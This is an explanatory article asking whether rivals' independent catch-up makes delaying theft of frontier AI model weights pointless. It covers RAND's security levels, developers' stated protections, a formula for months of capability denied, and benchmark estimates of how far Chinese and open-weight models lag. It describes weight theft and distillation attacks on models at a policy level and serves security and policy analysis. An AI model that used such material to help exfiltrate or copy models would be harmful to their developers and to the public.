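# Does independent catch-up by rival AI developers make delaying model theft pointless?

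## Weight theft and what delaying it is meant to achieve

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and modify the model without asking the company that trained it. Weight theft means copying a developer's weights without permission. Concern centres on states stealing the weights of frontier models, especially China stealing them from American companies. Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not they have been released. The problem does not arise for open-weight models, because their developers let anyone download the file.

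Many security specialists doubt that a company can keep out a determined leading state indefinitely. Much of the discussion therefore concerns theft delay, the extra time that security measures add before a theft succeeds. These measures cost money and slow research, and some critics think the delay achieves little because rival developers catch up within months through their own work.

### What a weights file contains

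A large language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. The weights are the multipliers and offsets in that arithmetic, and they start out more or less random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model makes predictions on a very large body of text and other data, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, a coder or a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. This stage includes reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

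The size of the resulting file depends on the number of weights, not on how much computation went into setting them. Training the same model for twice as long improves the weights but doesn't make the file bigger. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay written shortly after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage says that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, depending on numerical precision. Producing the weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For GPT-4, it also gives an estimate of thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU is the kind of chip used to train and run models.

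A developer pays once for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but pays for inference compute, the computing power used to run the trained model, with every use. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for models of that period. The only other thing the thief needs is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and developers find it harder to keep secret than the weights.

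### Weights, methods and outputs

A rival who wants a frontier developer's capabilities can obtain the model's weights, the research methods behind them, or the model's outputs. Arguments about theft often don't distinguish between these, although each gives the rival something quite different.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the finished model, including abilities that its owner has not released or has locked behind safeguards, and can train it further. The thief gets only that version, since the weights don't contain instructions for building its successor.

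Research methods, or "algorithmic insights", are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. They think guarding such insights against highly capable states could take isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and communication, some of which might need government support and years of preparation. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much. He considers this less harmful than it may seem, because a method is useful only to a developer with the chips to use it, and only for producing better weights or getting more out of existing ones.

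Distillation means training a model on the answers that a stronger model gives to its users. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and brings a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) from the security blog ai.rud.is. In September 2026 the company named the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking a model's weights, but it is better to separate distillation from weight theft when asking whether catch-up makes theft redundant, because distillation leaves the rival with a different model, which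 it has to train on its own chips and which may or may not be as good as the original.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

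| Level | Attackers that the system should withstand | What the level asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Modern cloud platforms and ordinary good practice |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Industry best practice without blind spots; central control over copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access; two independent layers of security |
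| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Critical protections in hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation except for production use; eight independent layers |

An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations in its class, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. An SL5 attack may involve a thousand specialists working for years on a single target, with a budget of up to $1 billion. On cost alone, that would have been a poor way to acquire GPT-4. But Brundage expected training runs soon to cost more than the roughly $1 billion reportedly spent on Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, and theft would then be cheaper than training. Theft becomes cheaper even sooner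 for a state that has already built its capabilities because, as RAND notes, the additional cost of one more operation is much lower than the total cost.

RAND judged that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible". Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the missing measures still needed development, some might take years to put in place, and the full set would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. A few considered the SL3 measures sufficient against everyone, while others maintained that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Estimates of how much a given measure delays such an operation therefore rest on judgement.

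### Where developers say they stand

A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* remarks that developers do not publish a RAND level for themselves. Anthropic has come closest to a public account. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, intended partly to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. The security half of ASL-3 required high protection against non-state attackers.

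When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's verdict on SL5 and conceded that the strongest measures in its previous policy might be impossible without collective action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some protections now depend on other companies matching them. Anthropic argues that it would otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would also be bad for safety. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole, including protection against insiders up to the chief executive. SL4 is one level below what is needed to stop the operations a leading state cares about most.

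According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard. It expects protecting weights to get harder because new data centres enlarge the area to defend and models improve faster than defences do. Stealing weights also becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close off legitimate ways for rivals to extract capabilities through distillation.

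In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity, though without matching physical security, and it planned to put some systems for running models into isolated environments soon. It aims to complete its broad programme for hardening internal systems by July 1, 2027. In the same document, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, including teams that build AI, as soon as early 2027. (Here, "AI-automated research" means AI systems doing a large share of the work of building their successors.) If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing could arrive some months before the hardening is complete.

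A particular model, GPT-6 Astra, prompted OpenAI to upgrade its security. Members of its technical staff said in August 2026 that the company was slowing down testing while it made the upgrades, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was also strengthening the encryption around Astra's weights. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, for which its own rules call for stronger safeguards even during development. None of these statements included a claim that OpenAI's security could withstand a leading state. Others have begun to work out what such a claim would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains a first revision of a standard for data centres at RAND's top security level.

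Better-established targets also appear vulnerable. RAND cites the US government's annual threat assessment, in which officials estimated that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States.

### Why delay, and what the months are for

An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the owner cannot take back a copied file, so preventing theft entirely would require every defence to hold for as long as the model matters. A more modest aim is a good chance, say four in five, that even a top-priority effort fails for a year or two. A delay that lasts until the model is no longer near the frontier achieves much of what prevention would, because the model is no longer worth much by the time it is stolen.

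Brundage also thinks a company could not sustain a measure that slowed its research by half, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, so companies tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage. He does not conclude that the effort is hopeless, because almost nobody who uses a model, researchers included, needs direct access to the weights, and a file of several terabytes is large enough for a data centre to control its movement. He proposes making the weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. The more cheaply a rival can rebuild a model, the less security it takes to make theft the worse option, and the less there is to gain from adding more.

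People who want to delay theft have several uses for the extra time, including safety work. A developer with a lead can use part of it to test a model, fix any problems found, or stop for a while. In 2026, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Such a pause is easier for a company when no competitor is running a copy of its best model.

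Defensive use is a more concrete reason for delay. A model that finds software flaws can help the people who maintain the software if they can use it before attackers have something equally good. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic limited its Mythos 5 model to invited participants in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. The National CIO Review reports that OpenAI is similarly releasing Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to its defensive security programme.

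The argument that delaying theft would help negotiation is more speculative. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels of capability, governments worldwide would see the dangers and coordinate on safeguards that no company can provide alone. It now describes government action on AI safety as slow, and under its roadmap a framework for policies on the pace of AI development is not due until January 2027. A delay of some months would give such efforts more time. It is hard to know whether a state that is still behind would bargain more readily than one that has just caught up.

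Another reason to delay theft is national advantage. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the greatest risk to American interests is the theft of models that companies are still developing, testing or using internally, because China could use them to strengthen its military and economy. They want the US government to help secure these models because they think the companies cannot do it alone.

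All of these uses depend on how long a rival goes without an equally capable model, and a rival can get one without stealing anything. The replication lag is the time between a developer completing a frontier model and a rival completing an equal one without stealing the weights. Nobody can observe this lag directly for a new model, so researchers estimate it from benchmarks, which are standardised tests, or from composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They usually report a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A government weighing the value of delaying theft needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two gaps are equal only if the follower advances from its current level to today's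 frontier as fast as the leader did.

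## The argument that catch-up makes delay pointless, and the timing that decides it

Getting from rapid catch-up to the conclusion that delaying theft is pointless takes four premises:

1. Rival developers match a new frontier model within months.
2. They do so independently, without the leader's weights or any other help that the leader could cut off.
3. The model they build is as good as the stolen original would have been, for whatever the rival wants to do with it.
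4. The months between the date of theft and the date of replication are worth little.

Someone who rejects any one of the four claims can accept the other three and still want the weights secured. For example, if catching up independently took five years, a rival that stole the weights after a month would gain nearly all of that time, however good its own model eventually became.

Independence matters because the leader can lengthen the lag of any rival that relies on its help. A Chinese developer that keeps up partly by distilling American models will find it harder to match one that its owner keeps in-house. Undetected theft would also make the observed lag shorter than the time independent replication takes, since outsiders can see when a rival has an equally capable model but not always how it got there. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a commission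 of the US Congress that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of distilling their models, which doesn't involve stealing weights. Theft may therefore explain none of the catch-up so far, but outsiders can't rule it out.

Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, also gives an example of something China could not learn by building an equally strong model of its own. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public when he testified, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Anyone with an exact copy can also search for flaws in a system that American companies rely on, without the provider watching.

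Premise 4 depends on what a state could achieve in half a year with a model it would otherwise have lacked, and on what defenders could do in that time, more than on AI development.

### Counting the months

How much delay can achieve depends on three dates, all counted in months from the day the leader completes its model. (The arithmetic here is this reference's own.) R is the replication lag. S is the date at which a thief would succeed against existing security, and S′ is the date at which the thief would succeed against better security. The rival gets an equally capable model by whichever route is quicker: at min(S, R) under existing security and at min(S′, R) under better security, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better security therefore denies the rival this many months:

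min(S′, R) − min(S, R)

| Replication lag (R) | Theft under existing security (S) | Theft under better security (S′) | Months denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

If a rival lags by seven months, roughly the average Just Security gives for Chinese models since 2023, it finishes its own comparable model in month 7. If theft would otherwise succeed in month 1, security that holds until month 4 delays the rival by three months. Security that holds for a year delays it by only six, because it has its own model by month 7. If existing defences would already hold until month 9, better ones don't delay the rival at all.

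Catch-up therefore limits the value of delay to R months. It eliminates that value only if theft would have come after replication anyway, meaning the company's existing security already outlasts its lead. That is hard to count on, because Anthropic admits that no frontier developer meets the standard for resisting the most capable states. Theft could also come late because the thief lacks interest. Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently, partly because its companies compete to spread cheap, good-enough models rather than to build the best one. He sees those motives growing now that the leading models offer an advantage in cyber operations and the companies that build them hold long lists of newly discovered software flaws.

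The cap also makes the defender's job easier, since defences against a rival seven months behind only need to hold for seven months. But any research time lost to security must be subtracted from the gain. Brundage's example of an intolerable measure is one that halves the speed of research. Over a year, a developer would lose six months of progress to it, as much as a year-long defence gains when R is 7. A measure that slows research by a twentieth would set the developer back about two and a half weeks.

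Nobody knows in advance when the rival will catch up independently (month R), which is a reason to aim for more delay than the best guess suggests. Suppose R is equally likely to be 4 or 10, for an average of 7, and theft would otherwise succeed in month 1. Defences that hold until month 7 then keep the model's capabilities from the rival for an average of 4.5 months, while defences that hold until month 12 do so for 6. If R were known to be exactly 7, the extra five months of protection would gain nothing.

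The lag also varies by thief. A state with no serious AI developers has to wait for an open-weight model. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, estimates that wait at 6 to 18 months after a closed laboratory has the capability. R would rise sharply for such a state if the best open-weight developers stopped releasing their models.

The formula covers only one model, but a state that can steal one can probably steal its successor too. The three or six months are therefore better understood as how far behind the rival stays for as long as the security holds. The formula also leaves out any time a thief needs before it can use a stolen model. Finally, it leaves out the help that a stolen model could give the rival's researchers in building their next one, and this omission understates what security protects.

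R starts when the developer finishes the model, because a thief can take the file as soon as it exists. Benchmark comparisons usually measure the gap between public releases instead. Suppose a developer releases a model three months after finishing it. A rival finishes an equal model six months after that release and releases it a month later. The gap between releases is seven months, but R is nine.

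Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, shows how an argument of this form can fail. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen intelligence, only more slowly, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The spies saved them months or even years in Holloway's view, as Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported it, and about two years according to estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists. (A biography of the British spy Melita Norwood credits her with saving five years, but History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the book controversial.) The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949, four years after the American test.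 On the two-year estimate, it would otherwise have waited until about 1951. It is harder to say whether the United States lost much by this. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West was not inclined to exploit its monopoly through expansion or attack, though two more years of it would have covered the outbreak of the Korean War. The comparison is also limited because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants after stealing the designs, in a project that by 1951 involved over 600,000 people. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points to enriched uranium as the bottleneck that made nuclear controls somewhat enforceable. A weights file is the finished product, so someone who steals one skips more of the work.

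### Who calls denial futile, and denial of what

Writers who call denial futile are mostly discussing something other than stolen weights. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, for example, was reacting to DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1. In *Import AI 397*, an issue of his newsletter, he took the release to mean that the proliferation of AI was guaranteed. DeepSeek had shown that 800,000 samples from a strong reasoning model could turn an ordinary language model into a reasoner. Before that, a government could have tried to contain the ability by restricting chips and electricity and by keeping companies from showing users their models' reasoning, which OpenAI already avoided doing. Once DeepSeek had published the weights and the training method, Clark wrote, "all these forms of control have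 become moot".

His claim is about how an ability spreads after one developer has given it away, and it depends on whoever copies it having a strong pretrained model to start from. It has little bearing on a newer model whose developer has released nothing.

Elly Rostoum comes closer to the full argument in an essay for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, written in 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. She thinks that keeping China from advanced AI is "likely to prove ephemeral". But she expects Beijing to need "a handful of years", and she credits restrictions on chip sales with giving American companies about that much lead time. If R is 36 months, theft in month 1 saves the rival 35 months, which is a strong reason to guard the weights. Her essay also doesn't depend on premise 2. She leaves open how much distillation went into K3 and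 R1, and argues that their success shows the talent of Chinese researchers either way.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* is more relevant to premise 4. It describes America's strategy of denying China technology as designed for a world that no longer exists. It would judge success by whether the best engineers still want to build companies in the United States and whether allies adopt American standards, rather than by whether China can replicate a particular model. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. If the goal is for the world to build on your models, having a closed model to yourself for a few months is worth little. But a government worried about what an adversary's hackers could do with that closed model has a different goal, and the article acknowledges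 that export controls may buy time.

*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the related argument that policy should shift from denying adversaries computing power to hardening deployed systems against misuse. But hardening takes time, so people who recommend it have a reason to want the extra months that delaying theft would provide.

### Why others would still guard the weights

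The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts much of the case against denial but still sees value in delay. She points out that once someone has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Trying to keep a fixed capability from terrorists for ever would therefore take increasingly intrusive controls and still fail. She calls the interval before the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", during which a country can train the operators of its infrastructure, build better defensive software or stockpile protective equipment. She favours lengthening it through limited measures to slow the spread and better forecasts of what is coming.

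Toner does not apply this argument to policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Such policies cover different systems as the frontier advances, and she thinks restrictions are more realistic there because so few organisations have the computing clusters to train these systems. Weight theft has features of both cases. The stolen model is at the frontier on the day of the theft, but its abilities are fixed from then on, and a rival's own developers will eventually match them.

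Others welcome the lag because it gives extra time. Lambert calls it a blessing that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed laboratory's capability, and he expects the best open models to fall further behind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander considers a future in which closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous. He takes the closed frontier to be about six months ahead, enough time for the closed systems to give warning and help plan a response. Both are writing about open models rather than theft, but their reasoning partly applies to theft too. If a state steals a closed model in month 1 and keeps it to itself, the buffer against that state shrinks to one month, while everyone else still has to wait for an open release.

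Covino and Delaney start from the same fact as the critics, a Chinese lag that they put at 7 to 10 months, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that such a short lead is fragile and that keeping it depends on protecting American breakthroughs from theft. The formula shows how both sides can be partly right, since a short lag leaves fewer months to protect, but early theft would eliminate nearly all of them.

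Brundage argues that weights still matter even if DeepSeek replicated o1 for a few million dollars, a figure he says is far below the total cost. GPT-4.5 cost much more than that to train, and he expected it to be far more capable than DeepSeek's models of the time once OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning to it at scale. By the time DeepSeek is spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training, he expects American companies to be even further ahead, provided the US government keeps its export controls. He also argues that distillation doesn't make the weights redundant, because R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks even if DeepSeek trained it partly on o1's outputs, which he had not seen anyone prove.

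This reply is weaker than it looks against premise 1. A leader can always be ahead even if a follower matches each of its models seven months later. To show that weights matter, Brundage needs the lag to be long for the most expensive models, which he expects because the rival is short of computing power. His other point is stronger. He distinguishes whether a particular set of weights deserves protection from whether to develop the means of protecting any weights at all. He argues that some future models will be worth guarding because they cost billions, were trained on sensitive data or are used for sensitive work. Strong defences may take years to build, so a developer that waits to find out how quickly rivals match such a model will have started too late.

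The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took less from DeepSeek's success than many people did because he already expected China to steal the models that matter. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025), he pictured AI systems that multiply the labour going into AI research tenfold sitting behind security no better than RAND's SL3, where thieves could easily get them if they wanted to. Systems that outperform top human experts would have SL4 at best, and thieves would probably get those too. He expected the defences to hold only for vastly superhuman systems, partly because AI systems would have helped to build those defences. Under the formula, if theft comes in month 1, the rival's arrival date is the same whether its own research would have taken seven months or twelve.

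Yet Greenblatt concedes that a more competitive Chinese industry makes security look "somewhat less appealing", and especially harder to sell politically. He also expects such an industry to adapt more quickly to whatever it steals. The numbers in the table, which are not his, show why he can concede this and still call marginal improvements in security important. When R falls from 12 months to 7, a defence that holds for a year loses almost half its value, from 11 months denied to 6. A modest improvement that moves theft from month 1 to month 4 denies the rival three months in either case. So faster catch-up weakens the argument for the most ambitious security programmes well before it touches the argument for basic ones. (Once thieves have the models, Greenblatt thinks, the main difference between the two sides will be their computing power.)

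### Catching up without the weights

The replication lag depends on how the follower catches up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could stay competitive. It can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leader does. It can copy the leader's methods by picking up gossip, hiring people who know them or reconstructing them from public information. Or it can use the leader's models, chiefly through distillation. Only the first gives the follower a chance of overtaking the leader, since the other two mainly help it keep up. Epoch AI doubts that all three together make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, though it admits that the evidence is thin.

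None of these routes requires stolen weights, so all of them count as replication. They differ in how far the leader can block them, which is the subject of premise 2. A company can do little about a rival with better ideas of its own. Guarding the weights doesn't stop researchers from talking or changing jobs, and other ways of stopping them have serious drawbacks. A company can control access to outputs, because it decides who may use the model. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. A lag measured on models that anyone could query may therefore underestimate the lag for a model whose developer restricts access.

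A follower that understood every innovation in a new model on the day of its release would still have to run its own training, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. On that assumption, R can't fall much below 3 for a follower that waits for the release, so a thief who succeeded in month 1 would still be about two months ahead.

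## How far behind Chinese and open-weight models measure on benchmarks

The claim that rivals match a new frontier model within months (premise 1) rests mostly on benchmark scores. Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times using its capabilities index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 the day after its release.

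| Model that trails | Period or date | Months behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 on average, reported as 3 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 or 6 on average, depending on the rule for a tie | Epoch AI |
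| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

The Chinese and open-weight rows overlap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Every figure is a backward-looking gap, meaning the age of the frontier model that the follower now equals.

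### How eight points became four months

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then gives each model the capability score that best fits all its results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

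In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that gap equals almost seven months of frontier progress, or about six and a half months at the 15 points a year estimated in an earlier fit. However, Epoch AI reports a lag of four months for the same period.

The difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty in the scores. For each day, it takes the best open model available and looks for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculating the index and comparing the two models each time. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these resamples, Epoch treats it as having caught up. When Epoch instead requires the open model's central estimate to be higher than the frontier model's,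 the average lag rises to six months, close to what the 8 points imply.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which had taken the lead on November 18, 2025. On central estimates, K2.6 was five months behind. If it counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which led until December 11, the gap is a little over four months.

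Six months is the better figure for valuing theft delay, because a state deciding whether it still needs to steal a model would want to know when its own model is probably as good. The lenient rule is a reasonable way to avoid claiming a gap that the data can't establish, but it counts the follower as caught up in nearly every doubtful case.

Different rules also help explain why Epoch AI's figure for Chinese models is higher than its figures for open ones. For the Chinese comparison, Epoch treats two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. The average also includes the 14 months it took for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4, in May 2024. The open-weight comparison includes American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which briefly closed the gap. Epoch rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

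Epoch describes its four-month gap for 2026 as slightly larger than the three-month gap it found in October 2025, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The earlier estimate had a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch calculated it differently, by measuring the time between the two groups at each score level instead of on each day.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When the frontier rose by 6 points a year, a model four months behind was 2 points short. At the current 14 points a year, it is almost 5 points short.

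### A test suite that DeepSeek did not choose

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two use non-public questions: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro did markedly worse than the leading American models on both, and on CAISI's test of hacking challenges.

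To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler relative of Epoch's method. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight and converted the results to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1260. The odds of success on a given task were therefore about three times as high for Opus 4.6 as for V4 Pro, and about twelve times as high for GPT-5.5.

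CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four are closer than they appear. In scores that Epoch published in September, V4 Pro has 149.2 points, just below GPT-5, so the two organisations rate the model about the same. But Epoch's average uses the best open model on each day, and Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost 2 points more. The rest of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule for ties. One weakness of CAISI's estimate is that CAISI had not yet published a full account of its method when it released the result.

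### Why a gap in percent is not a gap in months

CAISI's results also show why nobody can read a time lag off a difference in percentages. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out a day apart, so a single pair of models produced all of these gaps:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
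| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 78% | 44% | 34 |

A test shows little difference between a frontier model and a weaker one if it is so easy that both score close to 100 percent, however long the weaker one took to get there, or so hard that both score near the bottom. To convert a score into months behind the frontier, you need a record of when earlier frontier models reached the same score on the same test.

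Percentages mean even less on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model has 1,500 points and another has 1,470, the gap is 2 percent, and the higher-rated model is predicted to win about 54 percent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model would raise the gap to 6 percent without changing the predicted win rate. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline that China trails by a few percent on Arena how many months behind it is.

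The boldest reading of Kimi K3 relied partly on Arena rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, and had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, in the broader text ranking. Epoch's index also scores K3 and Opus 4.8 similarly, at 157.3 and 157.7. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 a month before Opus 4.8 came out. K3 could therefore have matched one company's flagship in seven weeks and still trailed the best American model by more than four months.

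The smallest lag in the first table comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. K3 ranked third on its index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index, and that its fixed weights don't reflect how hard each test is. On this view, the index measures everyday usefulness, where K3 is strong. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The choice of index also changes the forecast. If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but they will never do so on Epoch's index.

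Moonshot's own selection of benchmarks was even more favorable to K3. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Vision and agent tests made up 24 of the 35, and none tested work with very long documents.

### Tests whose questions stay private

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark or accidentally include its questions in the training data. If followers do this more than leaders, public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

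A 2026 analysis estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually every 5 percent, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one, which gave about 110 measurements. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap on private ones by almost half.

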